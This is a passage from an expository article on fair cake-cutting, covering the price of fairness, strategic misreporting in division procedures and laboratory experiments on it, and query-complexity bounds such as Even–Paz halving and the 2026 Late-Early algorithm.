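of the total. The loss is greatest when $m$ is close to $\sqrt{n}$. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the largest total can exceed the best proportional total by a factor of order $\sqrt{n}$, but not more. For envy-freeness they had the same lower bound, but their upper bound was only $n - \tfrac{1}{2}$.

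Bertsimas and colleagues closed this gap, as Barman, Bhaskar and Shah (2020), in *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, explain. They showed that the Nash solution never loses more than

$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n}$$

of the largest total. If $n$ is a square number, the example with $m=\sqrt{n}$ loses exactly this much. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) gives the exact maximum for every $n$. For three or more agents it equals the loss in the example above with the best whole number $m$:

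| Number of agents | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | 6.7% | 16.7% | 25% | 46.7% | 81% |

The figures in the table apply to both proportionality and envy-freeness. The Nash solution is envy-free, so requiring envy-freeness never causes a greater loss of total value than the table shows, and requiring proportionality alone can cause that much. Adding envy-freeness to proportionality therefore doesn't increase the worst-case loss, provided that shares may consist of separate parts. With 100 agents, equitability can reduce the total to less than 4% of the maximum, by the bounds of Caragiannis and colleagues, whereas the other two criteria always allow at least 19%.

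When each person must receive a single block, requiring envy-freeness can lower the total value below what proportionality allows. On the airtime, the Dubins–Spanier division is proportional and has the full total of 24. The best envy-free division into single blocks reaches only 21.5. It gives Ann the airtime up to 2.5, Carol the block from 2.5 to 4, and Bob the rest. Aumann and Dombb (2010) studied single-block divisions in general in *The Efficiency of Fair Division with Connected Pieces*, and *Redividing the Cake* (2016) reports that the worst-case price of proportionality remains of order $\sqrt{n}$.

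The price of fairness describes the best fair division, which a procedure may not find. The Selfridge–Conway procedure lost a twelfth of the total on a cake where another envy-free division would have lost nothing. Even the envy-free division with the largest total is not always Pareto efficient, and *Beyond Cake Cutting* (2022) cites work on the conditions that guarantee it is.

The results also depend on scaling everyone's values to add up to the same total. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* considers this reasonable when the values only express preferences, but not when they measure something comparable across participants, such as years of life gained from a transplant or minutes of flight delay. The Nash solution can lose more when the stakes are unequal, and the worst case arises when one participant has much more to gain than all the others.

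### The case for each criterion

Under the Dubins–Spanier division, Ann values her own piece at a third of the cake and Carol's at half. Whether she can fairly complain depends on what her equal claim entitles her to.

If Ann is entitled to a third of the cake, she has received it. The advantage of this view is that her entitlement does not depend on what the others hold, so they cannot affect it by trading with each other. Suppose they start from the exact division, in which each of the three has twenty minutes of every hour, and Bob gives Carol his twenty minutes of the fourth hour in return for fifteen minutes of the third. By their own measures, Bob gains 0.5 and Carol gains 1. Ann's share is unchanged, but she now envies Carol, who has five minutes more than she does. Ann values Carol's share at 6.25 and her own at 6. A defender of proportionality can say that Ann has no more reason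 to object after the trade than before it.

The case for envy-freeness starts from everyone's equal claim to every part of the cake. Ann can therefore reasonably ask why Carol should have the last three hours. Under the Dubins–Spanier procedure, the only reason is that Ann called first. She did so because she likes every hour equally and therefore reached her third soonest, which hardly justifies giving her a slot she likes less. An envy-free division avoids this problem because nobody prefers another person's share. If the whole cake is divided, it also gives everyone a proportional share. Segal-Halevi and colleagues describe envy-freeness as the common fairness criterion in economics, and Barman and colleagues consider it the most compelling one in earlier work.

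Ann envies Carol because she values Carol's piece at 9 and her own at only 6. Equitability would instead compare Ann's 6 with the 12 that Carol assigns to her own piece.

Envy-freeness is hardest to defend on the cake where Ann had no use for the second hour. If everyone must have a single block, envy-freeness limits Bob and Carol to 6 each, when they could have 7.5 without reducing Ann's 6. Ann could object that the gain comes from an hour she gave up and that she should have part of it, but under the single-block rule she would not get more by refusing the change.

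*Fair Division via Social Comparison* (2016) studies local versions of both criteria, in which people compare their shares only with those of certain others. If Ann never learned what Carol received, her preference for Carol's slot might not count against the division under a local criterion, though it would under ordinary envy-freeness.

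## Can a participant gain by lying, and what do people do in experiments?

An honest agent gets her guaranteed share whatever the others do, as Steinhaus pointed out, but she may get more by lying. Segal-Halevi, Nitzan and colleagues (2015), in *Fair and Square*, compare this with an auction in which the highest bidder pays her own bid. A bidder who would pay up to 100 and knows that nobody else will go above 60 should bid 61. In cake-cutting, demanding a larger slice before leaving is like bidding low, and it is safe if the agent knows how much the others will demand.

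### A profitable lie in each procedure

Suppose that Ann knows how Bob and Carol value the six hours, and that both of them are honest. She can then gain in every procedure described so far:

| Procedure | Ann's lie | Honest value | Value after the lie | If she is wrong about the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose with Carol | cuts at 3.49, not 3 | 9 | 10.47 | 7.53 |
| Lone divider | cuts at 2.49 and 3.99, not 2 and 4 | 6 | 7.47 | 4.5 |
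| Last diminisher, Ann last in line | trims the slice to 2.49, not 2 | 6 | 7.47 | never below 6 |
| Dubins–Spanier | calls at 2.49, not 2 | 6 | 7.47 | about 4.5 |
| Selfridge–Conway | cuts at 2 and 5, not 2 and 4 | 7 | 9.33 | 5.5 |

In cut-and-choose, only the cutter can gain by lying, because the chooser already takes the piece she prefers. Carol's midpoint is 3.5, so if Ann cuts just before it, Carol still takes the right side. If Carol's midpoint were 3.4, she would take the left side and leave Ann with two and a half hours. *The complexity of cake cutting with unequal shares* (2017) describes the same lie in a procedure where both players mark their midpoints. The player with the left-hand mark moves it to just before the other player's.

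As lone divider, Ann makes the first block worth 5.94 to Bob, just under the 6 he needs to accept it. Bob and Carol accept the other two blocks, so Ann gets the first. If she has misjudged Bob and he takes the first block, she may be left with the middle one, which is only an hour and a half long.

With the moving knife, Ann waits to call until the knife has almost reached 2.5, where Bob would call. Carol calls next, at 3.66, and Bob gets the rest. Under honest play Carol left last, with a share worth 12 to her. Now she gets only her guaranteed 6 and envies Bob. Ann risks being left with only an hour and a half if one of the others calls shortly before 2.49 and the other calls about two hours later.

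In last diminisher, the last person in line can lie without knowing anything about the others. Suppose Ann is last, and Bob has already trimmed the slice to 2.5 when it reaches her. She can shave off a sliver and take the rest, which is always at least as good for her as trimming it to a third. Bob and Carol then divide what remains at 3.99, and nobody envies anyone, although there was envy when everyone was honest. The result is almost exactly the best envy-free division into single blocks.

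The same can happen when everyone lies. In Brânzei and Miltersen's *Equilibrium Analysis in Cake Cutting*, it is typically not an equilibrium for everyone to play honestly, meaning that somebody could do better by changing her strategy. *An Algorithmic Framework for Strategic Fair Division* (2013) reports their result that the Dubins–Spanier procedure has near-equilibria with almost no envy, at least if agents may use only simple strategies in which each sets a threshold for calling.

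When Ann lies in the Selfridge–Conway procedure, Bob values her three blocks at 3, 12 and 3, so he trims the middle one down to its first half hour. Carol takes the last hour, Bob has to take the trimmed piece, and Ann gets the first two hours. Carol then divides the two and a half hours of trimmings, Bob chooses first, and Ann takes a part about 67 minutes long. Ann ends up with a third more than she would get by being honest, and still nobody envies anybody. But if Carol valued every hour equally, she would take the first two hours herself. Ann would get the last hour plus fifty minutes of the trimmings, which she would value at 5.5, and she would value Carol's share at 8.5.

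A liar may even accept envying someone else in order to get a larger share. *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* gives an example in which the cutter in the Selfridge–Conway procedure raises her share from a third of the cake to four ninths by lying, although she values another person's share at five ninths. The paper also shows how tempting lying can be. Suppose Ann wanted only the first two hours, Bob only the middle two and Carol only the last two. An honest Ann would cut her own two hours into thirds and might get only one of them. If she cut at hours 2 and 4 instead, she would get everything she wanted.

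### How much a liar has to know

Most authors who call these procedures truthful assume that people are cautious. Walsh, in *Online cake cutting*, quotes Brams, Jones and Klamler's assumption that each person makes the piece she can guarantee herself as large as possible, and never risks it for the chance of a better one. *A Cryptographic Moving-Knife Cake-Cutting Protocol* (2012) accordingly calls cut-and-choose truthful for risk-averse players.

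Even a cautious agent may lie once she knows something about the others. In 2023, Bu, Song and Tao proposed a criterion that rules out only safe lies, which sometimes help the liar and never hurt her. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) turns this criterion into a scale by counting how many other agents' reports a liar must know before she has a safe lie. A higher number means the procedure is harder to exploit.

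On the airtime, knowing one other agent is enough. Suppose Ann knows Bob's valuation but nothing about Carol's, and plans to call at 2.49. If Carol does not call before then, Ann gets 7.47. If Carol calls first, at some point $c$ between 2 and 2.49, Bob calls next at $2c-1$, and Ann gets the rest, which is worth

$$3\,\bigl(6-(2c-1)\bigr) = 21 - 6c \;\ge\; 6.06$$

to her. Either way she has more than the 6 that honesty would have brought. The low figure in the table therefore applies only if she is wrong about Bob too.

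*Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* uses a different test, meant for people who can't work through every case. A lie is obvious if either its best or its worst possible outcome is better than the corresponding outcome of being honest. The Dubins–Spanier procedure allows no obvious lie in the version where agents mark the cake. An honest agent's worst outcome is a third of the cake, and no other mark can raise that minimum. Her best outcome is all or nearly all of the cake's value to her, which she gets if the others take slices she considers worthless. The procedure is still proportional and gives out the whole cake, so this weaker kind of truthfulness is compatible with fairness.

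### Truthful procedures and their price

The discrete procedures considered here cannot be strategy-proof in the economists' strict sense, under which nobody can ever gain by lying. Brânzei and Miltersen, in *A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting* (2015), proved that any deterministic strategy-proof protocol for two agents that uses Robertson–Webb queries is a dictatorship, in which one fixed agent always gets the entire cake. With more than two agents, there is always somebody who gets nothing.

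The theorem applies to what Brânzei and Miltersen call hungry agents, who attach some value to every part of the cake, and it has some technical conditions. Suppose a referee cut the six hours at 3 without asking anyone, and Ann took the half she preferred. Neither she nor Carol could gain by lying, and neither would get everything, so the conditions must exclude this rule. The rule would also be unfair, because Ann is indifferent between the halves, and if she took the right one, Carol would be left with a share she values at 6 out of 18.

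Having each agent report her whole valuation, instead of answering queries, helps when preferences are simple. A valuation is piecewise uniform if the agent values certain parts of the cake equally per unit of length and the rest not at all. Chen, Lai, Parkes and Procaccia designed a mechanism for such agents that is truthful, proportional and envy-free, according to *Equivalence of Models of Cake-Cutting Protocols* (2021), though it may throw some cake away. *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal* (2018) shows that a mechanism for two such agents can be truthful and envy-free without discarding any cake.

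Bob's and Carol's valuations are piecewise constant, with different values in different hours. Bu, Song and Tao proved that for such valuations no deterministic mechanism is both truthful and proportional, even with two hungry agents and even if it may discard cake. *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting* (2017) had already shown that a truthful mechanism cannot be even approximately proportional if it must give everyone a single block or waste nothing.

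If the referee divides the cake into three shares and hands them out by lot, Ann cannot gain on average by lying. The three shares together are worth 18 to her whatever she tells him, so on average she gets 6. If the reports are honest and the referee can find an exact division, she gets 6 for certain. Brânzei and Miltersen describe randomised protocols that are truthful in this average sense and approximately fair. The drawback, as with any exact division, is that nobody benefits from differences in taste.

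### What people did in the laboratory

These results show when a participant can gain by lying, but not whether people find such lies or what happens to the division when they try. Maria Kyropoulou, Josué Ortega and Erel Segal-Halevi ran two experiments to find out. In the first, at the University of Essex in July 2018, 133 people divided cakes with computer programs that always played honestly, though the participants did not know their opponents were programs. In the second, in Mannheim and Heidelberg in autumn 2019, 114 people divided cakes with each other. Most participants were undergraduates.

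The cake was a line on a screen, and the parts a participant wanted were green. Getting all the green parts was worth 120 points, which the experimenters converted into money. Participants used each procedure seven times with the same opponents and the same valuations, and saw the opponents' valuations before the last two rounds. The experimenters recommended the honest cut on the screen and stated how many points it guaranteed, but added that a different cut might bring more or fewer.

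Many participants ignored the advice. The rate of manipulation was at least 40% in every procedure and reached 85% in some. Selfridge–Conway was the only procedure in which honest first cuts were consistently more common than dishonest ones. Its rate of honest play exceeded that of the two three-person proportional procedures by 17 percentage points in the first experiment and 29 in the second. This may be because participants did not see how to exploit it, rather than because they respected it more, since the screen described its later steps only as "a complex procedure".

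For the procedures with three people, the results were as follows:

| | Last diminisher | Dubins–Spanier | Selfridge–Conway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions with envy, against programs | 49% | 64% | 29% |
| Divisions with envy, among people | 19% | 24% | 16% |
| Average points against programs, honest / strategic | 40 / 42 | 40 / 52 | 40 / 49 |
| Average points among people, honest / strategic | 79 / 68 | 75 / 77 | 53 / 51 |

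Selfridge–Conway thus lost its guarantee against envy but still produced less envy than the other two. The difference is clear in the first experiment. In the second it is only 5 percentage points, and it is no longer statistically significant after allowing for the effect that people in the same session had on each other. There were only eight sessions. Each procedure also had its own set of valuations, so some of the difference may come from the cakes. Envy was more common in the first experiment because every participant there was the first cutter, the role most exposed to envy.

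Lying brought gains against honest programs in the Dubins–Spanier and Selfridge–Conway procedures, but not among people. When people played last diminisher with each other, honest players averaged 11 points more than the others. In the first experiment, when four people used the Dubins–Spanier procedure, honest players averaged 30 points and the others 19. These averages do not prove that honesty caused the higher scores, because the participants chose whether to lie. The experimenters had picked valuations under which a well-chosen lie would bring a large gain, so the liars' low scores suggest that they lied badly.

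In cut-and-choose, about 70% to 76% of the cutters moved their cut at least once in a direction that could only hurt them. For example, if Ann cuts at 3 and Carol takes the right side, Ann learns that Carol's midpoint lies further right. Cutting at 2.5 the next time can only leave Ann with a smaller left piece. Even so, envy was rare in cut-and-choose, at 7% of divisions in the first experiment and 4% in the second. Over the seven rounds of each procedure, honest play and envy both became less common as people learned what their opponents wanted.

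The experimenters calculated envy from the tastes they had assigned to participants, which were represented by green segments. A division counted as envious if anyone would have scored more points with another share. A questionnaire at the end asked how fair each procedure had seemed, but the researchers did not analyse the answers because participants might have said what they thought was expected. The screen had called Selfridge–Conway "Super Fair" in the first experiment and "Double Knife" in the second. The study therefore has no result on perceived fairness, and cannot show whether people who lose a piece of land or an heirloom they care about would feel the same envy.

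Results from experiments with other goods are mixed on whether complicated procedures are worth the extra effort. *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* cites a 2004 study by Schneider and Krämer in which participants allocated indivisible goods, with money as compensation. Sophisticated procedures gave better results than divide-and-choose when everyone followed the rules, but lost most of that advantage when participants could act strategically.

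### Simulated lies about real land

The cakes used in laboratory experiments are small and artificial. Shtechman, Gonen and Segal-HaLevi (2021), in *Fair cake-cutting algorithms with real land-value data*, instead simulated the division of land among 4 to 128 agents. They used maps of estimated forestry profits in New Zealand and of property prices in Israel and Tel Aviv, with a map of random values for comparison. To give the agents different tastes, they added random variation to each map. In one version the variation was spread over the whole map, and in the other each agent had a favourite spot.

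They measured lying in an adaptation of the Even–Paz procedure, which repeatedly splits the land and the agents in two. One agent knew what the others would do and chose the most profitable mark at each step, while the others stayed honest. With 128 agents on the New Zealand map, the average gain was between 0.9% and 2.2%, depending on the rule for choosing the direction of the cuts. The largest gain by any agent was 15.5%. Under the rule that allowed this gain, 28.6% of the agents would have lost by lying, because a mark that helped at one step could hurt the agent at a later one. Under most of the other rules, fewer than 3% would have lost.

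Ann's gains on the airtime were much larger, between 16% and 33%, probably because she, Bob and Carol have very different tastes. A liar profits from the gap between her own mark and the next one, and these gaps are small when 128 people value land in broadly similar ways.

Shtechman and colleagues conclude that one can advise people to report honestly even though the procedure is not strategy-proof. For large groups the advice seems sound, since a real participant would know far less than the simulated liar. But that liar looked only one step ahead, so a better strategist might gain more. The simulations also did not include several people lying at once, and they tested lies only in a proportional procedure. That procedure left considerable envy even when everyone was honest. When 128 agents each had a favourite spot in New Zealand, the most envious agent typically valued someone else's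 plot at least a fifth more than her own.

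## How many cuts and questions does a proportional division need?

Last diminisher gives everyone a fair share, but the work grows with the square of the number of agents. In his 1948 article, Steinhaus remarked that finding the smallest number of cuts for a fair division raises interesting mathematical problems. The main question about cuts stayed open until June 2026.

The "cuts" in that question are the marks that agents must make before a referee knows where to put the $n-1$ actual cuts.

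### Halving the group

In 1984, Shimon Even and Azaria Paz published a faster method, which splits the cake and the agents at the same time. Number each agent's possible marks, so that her mark $j$ is the point with $j$ $n$-ths of the cake's value to its left, by her own measure. When $n$ is a power of two, the method runs as follows:

1. All the agents give their middle mark, number $n/2$.
2. The referee cuts at the $(n/2)$-th of these marks, counting from the left. The agents who made the $n/2$ leftmost marks will share the left part, and the others will share the right part.
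3. Each group repeats the step on its own part. The left group gives mark $n/4$ and the right group mark $3n/4$, and so on until each part has only one agent.

A group with an odd number of members splits as evenly as it can.

An agent in the left group marked the middle at or before the cut, so she values the left part at half the cake or more. Likewise, everyone in the right group values the right part at half or more. The later cuts work in the same way. Whoever ends up with block $j$ values it at $1/n$ of the cake or more, because it contains the stretch between her marks $j-1$ and $j$, which is worth exactly $1/n$ to her.

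Suppose Dave joins Ann, Bob and Carol, and values the six hours at 1, 1, 1, 3, 6 and 6. A fair share is now worth 4.5. The agents' marks would be:

| | Mark 1 | Mark 2 | Mark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Bob | 2.25 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Carol | 2.625 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Dave | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.25 |

The referee first asks everyone for mark 2 and cuts at 3. Ann and Bob share the left part, so the referee asks them for mark 1 and cuts at 1.5. Carol and Dave share the right part, so the referee asks them for mark 3 and cuts at 4.5. From left to right, the blocks go to Ann, Bob, Carol and Dave, who value their own blocks at 4.5, 7, 7.5 and 9 respectively.

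In the more usual version, each group halves the part it shares instead of using marks on the whole cake. Carol and Dave would then get 6 and 12, but the referee might also have to ask the agents who share a part what it is worth to them.

Lecture slides by Shah, a computer scientist in Toronto, give the total as $n \log_2 n$ marks, because there are $\log_2 n$ rounds and each agent makes one mark per round. For four agents this is 8 marks, only one fewer than the 9 turns of last diminisher. For 8 agents it is 24 marks against 35 turns, and for 64 agents 384 against 2,079.

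### Finding the order is like sorting

Woeginger and Sgall proved that if everyone must get a single block, any deterministic procedure needs at least on the order of $n \log n$ queries in the worst case. They constructed cakes that the agents can share in only one left-to-right order, which the referee has to find.

In these cakes, every agent's mark 1 lies in one tiny stretch, every mark 2 in another stretch further right, and so on. Each agent has a secret place in the order. In stretch $i$, the agent with place $i$ has the $i$-th mark from the left, after the marks of all agents with earlier places and before those of all agents with later places.

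If the referee hands out the blocks in any other order, then for some neighbouring blocks $i$ and $i+1$, the owner of the left block has place $i$ or later and the owner of the right block has place $i$ or earlier. The left owner needs the cut between them to fall at or after her mark $i$, and the right owner needs it to fall at or before her own mark $i$. But the right owner's mark comes before the left owner's, so no cut satisfies both.

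An opponent who makes up the answers can reveal very little with each one. If the referee asks an agent for mark $i$, he learns only whether her place is before $i$, exactly $i$, or after $i$. An evaluation query has at most two possible answers. After $q$ queries there are therefore at most $3^q$ different records of answers, while the agents can stand in $n!$ orders. The referee can be sure of the right one only if

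$$3^q \ge n!, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q \ge \log_3(n!).$$

The lower bound on the number of queries is of order $n \log n$ for $n$ agents. It is 10 queries for 8 agents and 187 for 64, about half the number Even and Paz's method uses.

The proof fails if a share may consist of separate pieces. In the same cakes, each agent values only $n+1$ tiny spots, each worth $1/(n+1)$ of the cake to her. Any two of her spots are worth more than $1/n$, and different agents' spots don't overlap except at the left end. The referee can therefore give each agent two of her spots after a number of queries proportional to $n$.

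Edmonds and Pruhs (2011) closed this gap with a different argument in *Cake Cutting Really Is Not a Piece of Cake*. If the cake has length 1, fewer than half of the agents can have shares longer than $2/n$, because the shares' total length is at most 1. At least half of the agents therefore need a share that is both thin, with length at most $2/n$, and rich, with value at least $1/n$.

An opponent can make such a share hard to find by splitting the cake into thirds, with half of an agent's value in one third and a quarter in each of the others. He splits each third in the same way, down to intervals of length $2/n$. A rich interval must lie in the valuable third at roughly two fifths of the levels or more. When the referee asks about a point, the opponent places it in a less valuable third at every level he has not yet fixed, so each query reveals at most two valuable thirds on the way down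 to any interval. There are about $\log_3 n$ levels, so each of these agents must answer on the order of $\log n$ queries, which again makes $n \log n$ in all. The bound still holds if each agent is to get only a hundredth of a fair share.

This argument does not apply to a referee who chooses at random, because a random stretch of length $1/n$ has a good chance of being rich enough. But randomness does not help if everyone must get a single block. Arndt, Pruhs and Tran (2026) proved this in *An Ω(n log n) Randomized Lower Bound for Cutting a Cake* by drawing the secret order at random. Each answer divides the orders that are still possible into at most three groups, so even the average number of queries is at least about $\log_3(n!)$. For scattered shares, nobody knows whether the number of queries a randomised procedure needs could be proportional to $n$.

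### Counting marks but not evaluations

These bounds count both marks and valuations, whereas Even and Paz counted only marks. Edmonds and Pruhs saw no reason why heirs should find it easier to value a part of an estate than to mark one off. In their 1998 textbook, Robertson and Webb justified keeping the number of cuts small by saying that nobody wants "a pile of crumbs", but admitted that the real interest was mathematical. Avoiding crumbs is a weak reason if agents only mark the cake and the referee makes $n-1$ cuts at the end.

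Still, the choice makes a large difference, as a randomised version of Even and Paz's method shows. To split a group, the referee picks a random member and asks for her middle mark. Everyone else only evaluates the part to its left, which tells him whose marks would lie on which side. If hers is not the mark he needs, he picks again at random from the agents on the correct side. On average this takes on the order of $\log k$ marks for a group of $k$. If it took exactly $\log_2 k$, then 64 agents would make

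$$6 + 2\cdot 5 + 4\cdot 4 + 8\cdot 3 + 16\cdot 2 + 32\cdot 1 = 120$$

marks, fewer than two each. The total number of marks is of order $n$, with evaluations of order $n \log n$.

If the referee does not pick agents at random, an opponent can arrange for each agent picked to have an extreme mark, so that every mark rules out only one agent. Even and Paz conjectured that no deterministic procedure could use only $O(n)$ marks, meaning at most a constant times $n$. Robertson and Webb said they would bet against any substantial improvement on $n \log_2 n$, but acknowledged that they had lost bets before.

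Exact answers were known only for very small groups. Woeginger and Sgall list procedures with three marks for three agents, four for four and six for five, and for these groups fewer marks are not enough. With only $n-1$ marks, the best possible guarantee is $1/(2n-2)$ of the cake. For four agents, that is a sixth instead of a quarter.

There were also signs that the conjecture might be wrong. Woeginger and Sgall showed that $20(n-1)$ marks are enough if each agent accepts 90% of a fair share. They also noticed that their hard cakes became much easier if evaluations were not counted. Once the referee finds an agent whose place is exactly $i$, he can use the others' evaluations at her mark $i$ to determine who comes before her and who comes after. Edmonds and Pruhs asked in 2011 whether $O(n)$ marks and $O(n^2)$ evaluations could be enough for exact fairness.

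### The Late-Early algorithm

Arndt, Im and colleagues (2026) proved in June that they are enough, in *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake*. Pruhs is one of the four authors, and the title is a reply to that of his earlier article.

They had set out to prove the conjecture, and succeeded for "position-oriented" single-block procedures, which collect all the marks they need with one number before moving on to another. Last diminisher and Even and Paz's method both work this way. But the proof did not cover procedures that put a series of questions to one agent, so they looked for a procedure of that kind.

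Suppose the referee starts with Bob. Call Bob early at $j$ if his mark $j$ is among the $j$ leftmost marks with that number, and late at $j$ otherwise. To find out which he is, the referee needs one mark from Bob and an evaluation from everyone else. If Bob is early at 1, his mark is the leftmost and he can take the first slice, as in last diminisher. If he is late at $n-1$, his mark is the rightmost and he can take the last slice. Otherwise, he is late at 1 and early at $n-1$, so he must be late at some $j$ and early at $j+1$. The stretch between these two marks is a late-early piece, and Bob values it at exactly $1/n$ of the cake.

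Suppose Bob takes this piece. Because he is late at $j$, at least $j$ other agents have their mark $j$ at or to the left of his. Each of them values the cake to the left of Bob's piece at $j/n$ or more, enough for $j$ people. Because he is early at $j+1$, at least $n-j-1$ others have their mark $j+1$ at or to the right of his. Each of them values the cake to the right of Bob's piece at $(n-j-1)/n$ or more, enough for $n-j-1$ people. If every agent is willing to join at least one side, the referee can form two groups of the right size and repeat the procedure in each.

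On the four-agent cake, Bob is late at 1, because Ann's mark 1 comes before his. He is early at 2 and also at 3, where only Dave's mark is further right. His late-early piece therefore runs from 2.25 to 3. Ann takes everything to the left, worth 6.75 to her, and Carol and Dave share the last three hours by cut-and-choose. This takes four marks instead of eight, three from Bob and one from Carol. But it also takes ten evaluations, so the agents answer 14 questions instead of 8.

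To find $j$ with few marks, the referee searches inwards from both ends. He tests Bob at 1 and $n-1$, then at 2 and $n-2$, then at 4 and $n-4$, and finishes by repeatedly halving the remaining range. The number of marks is of the order of the logarithm of the distance from $j$ to the nearer end. Uneven splits therefore need few marks, and even splits quickly make the groups small, so the total stays proportional to $n$, as in the calculation for 64 agents.

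The remaining difficulty is an agent whose marks $j$ and $j+1$ both lie inside Bob's piece. She values the cake on each side of it too little to join either group. Let $I$ be the number of these inside agents. Let $O$ be the number of outside agents, whose two marks enclose Bob's piece and who would accept either side, and let $L$ be the number whose two marks both come before Bob's corresponding marks. Since Bob is late at $j$ and early at $j+1$,

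$$L + O \ge j \ge L + I,$$

so there are at least as many outside agents as inside ones. Inside agents are therefore a sign that the cake has more than one fair division.

The full algorithm uses this flexibility: it cuts only at the left end of Bob's piece and doesn't give the piece to anyone. Bob and the inside agents join the right-hand group and value its part highly enough for the whole group. The other members may value it at up to $1/n$ of the cake less than that. But if the first slice goes to whichever of Bob and the inside agents would call first under a moving knife, all the others value the rest highly enough. Last diminisher would therefore still work in this group, so a fair division exists and the algorithm can continue with its own faster search. The referee actually works with two agents at a time, so that the left-hand group also has a member who values its part highly enough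 for everyone in it.

Everyone still gets a single block. The algorithm makes $O(n)$ marks but up to the order of $n^2$ evaluations, so Even and Paz's method remains better when marks and evaluations count equally. Arndt and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could use $O(n)$ marks and only $O(n \log n)$ evaluations. In August 2026, Nisarg Shah announced one that comes close, with $O(n)$ marks and $O(n^{1+\varepsilon})$ evaluations for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. He found it with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and plans to release the proof once it is easier to read.

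### Unequal claims

If people are entitled to different fractions of the cake, they can play as several clones each, but this is slow. With entitlements of 50%, 49% and 1%, there would be 100 clones, who would make more than 600 marks by Even and Paz's method. Ágnes Cseh and Tamás Fleiner give a method in *The complexity of cake cutting with unequal shares* that needs at most

$$2(n-1)\lceil \log_2 D \rceil$$

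queries, where $D$ is the common denominator of the entitlements. For these three people that is 28.

Suppose Ann and Carol are each due one fifth of the six hours and Bob three fifths. Each of them marks the point that divides the cake in the ratio 2 to 3, the closest to half possible in fifths. Ann's mark is at 2.4, Bob's at 2.7 and Carol's at 3.2. The referee adds up the claims from the left until they reach the two fifths in the left part. Ann's one fifth is too little, but adding Bob's three fifths exceeds it, so the referee cuts at Bob's mark and splits his claim between the two parts. Bob and Ann share the left part with claims of one fifth each, and Bob and Carol share the right part with claims of two fifths and one fifth. After seven marks in all, Ann has 4.05, Carol 4.4 and Bob 12.9, against claims of 3.6, 3.6 and 10.8. With equal claims, the method reduces to Even and Paz's halving.

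The number of queries grows with the denominator, and an irrational share has no denominator. Brandl and Mackenzie (2026), in *Dividing a Cake for the Irrationally Entitled*, imagine a will that divides land between a child and a grandchild. The child's share $x$ must equal the ratio of the grandchild's share to the child's, so $x = (1-x)/x$, and $x$ is irrational, about 0.618.

There are finite procedures for such cases, and a simple one shows why their length can have no limit. The child marks off a part $P$ that is worth exactly $x$ to her. If the grandchild values the rest at $1-x$ or more, they are done. If not, he values $P$ at some $y > x$. The child then keeps the rest, and the grandchild gets a fraction $a$ of $P$. Both receive their due if

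$$\frac{1-x}{y} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{1-x}{x}.$$

If $y = 0.7$, they can use $a = 3/5$ and divide $P$ with Cseh and Fleiner's method. If $y = 0.619$, the simplest fraction in the range is 21/34. The less they disagree about $P$, the larger the denominator and the more queries the method requires.

Brandl and Mackenzie proved that no procedure can avoid this. If the common denominator of the entitlements is greater than $c$, no procedure for $n$ agents can guarantee to finish within

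$$\left\lfloor \log_2 \log_2 \left(2c^{1/(n-1)}\right) \right\rfloor$$

queries. For two agents and $c$ equal to a million, this is only 4, while Cseh and Fleiner's method may need 40. But the bound grows without limit as $c$ does, so a single irrational entitlement rules out any bounded protocol. Envy-free division among people with equal claims, by contrast, is bounded, and Aziz needs only on the order of $n^7 \log n$ queries for it. The two heirs could avoid the problem by rounding their shares to 61.8% and 38.2%. At most 18 queries would then be enough, and the child would lose less than a hundredth of a percent of the land.

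Unequal claims can also force people to accept shares made up of separate pieces, as Bob did. Kawase, Roy and Sanpui (2026), in *Exact Cut Complexity of Equal-Length Proportional Cake Cutting*, report that $3n-4$ actual cuts are always enough and that some cakes need $2n-2$.

### Shares of equal length

Sometimes the size of a share is fixed in advance, as with appointment slots or standard plots of land. Each agent must then get exactly $1/n$ of the cake's length and value her share at no less than $1/n$ of the whole. Kawase and colleagues proved in 2026 that $2n-2$ actual cuts are always enough and sometimes necessary, which is twice the $n-1$ needed without the length condition.

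To see why so many cuts may be necessary, suppose three people want only the first two of the six hours, and value every minute of them equally. Each must get exactly forty minutes of those two hours, because if anyone got more, someone else would get less than a third. Each must also get eighty minutes of the other four hours to reach the required two hours. Dividing each part among three people takes two cuts, so four are needed in all. With $n$ people, the same argument gives $n-1$ cuts in each part. Ann, Bob and Carol need only two cuts, because the three two-hour blocks are already a proportional division.

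The proof that $2n-2$ cuts are enough uses a theorem from topology and does not show how to find them. No deterministic protocol with Robertson–Webb queries can find an exact solution for every cake in finitely many steps, even for two people with the same valuation. Each of those two must get exactly half the length and exactly half the value, a condition as strict as the exact halves in Austin's procedure. Two moving knives again solve the problem for two people. Ann values every hour equally, so when she and Carol cut at 0.6 and 3.6 in Austin's procedure, each got three hours that she valued at exactly half. If each agent accepts a share that falls short of her due by up to $\varepsilon$ of the cake's value, $O(n^2/\varepsilon)$ queries are enough, still with at most $2n-2$ cuts.

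## Can envy be avoided among any number of people?

With three people, one round of trimming creates the only domination that the Selfridge–Conway procedure needs. Larger groups need more dominations, and a protocol has to be designed to create them. Brams and Taylor found a way to do this in 1995, so envy can always be avoided in a finite number of steps. It took another 31 years to find out how many questions are necessary.

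### Why the first protocol had no limit

Protocols for larger groups share a basic plan. The agents divide part of the cake without envy, which gives one agent a lead over another. They then keep dividing the remainder without envy, which cannot reduce the lead, until the leader values the remainder at no more than her lead. She then dominates the other agent.

How long this takes depends on the size of the lead. In Core, a procedure that Aziz and Mackenzie introduced later, one agent cuts the remainder into $n$ pieces she values equally. After some trimming, she and at least one other agent hold pieces that she values at a full $n$-th of the remainder. This leaves at most $(n-2)/n$ of the remainder's value to her, which is half when there are four agents. A tiny lead therefore takes many repetitions, as in the halving loop described earlier.

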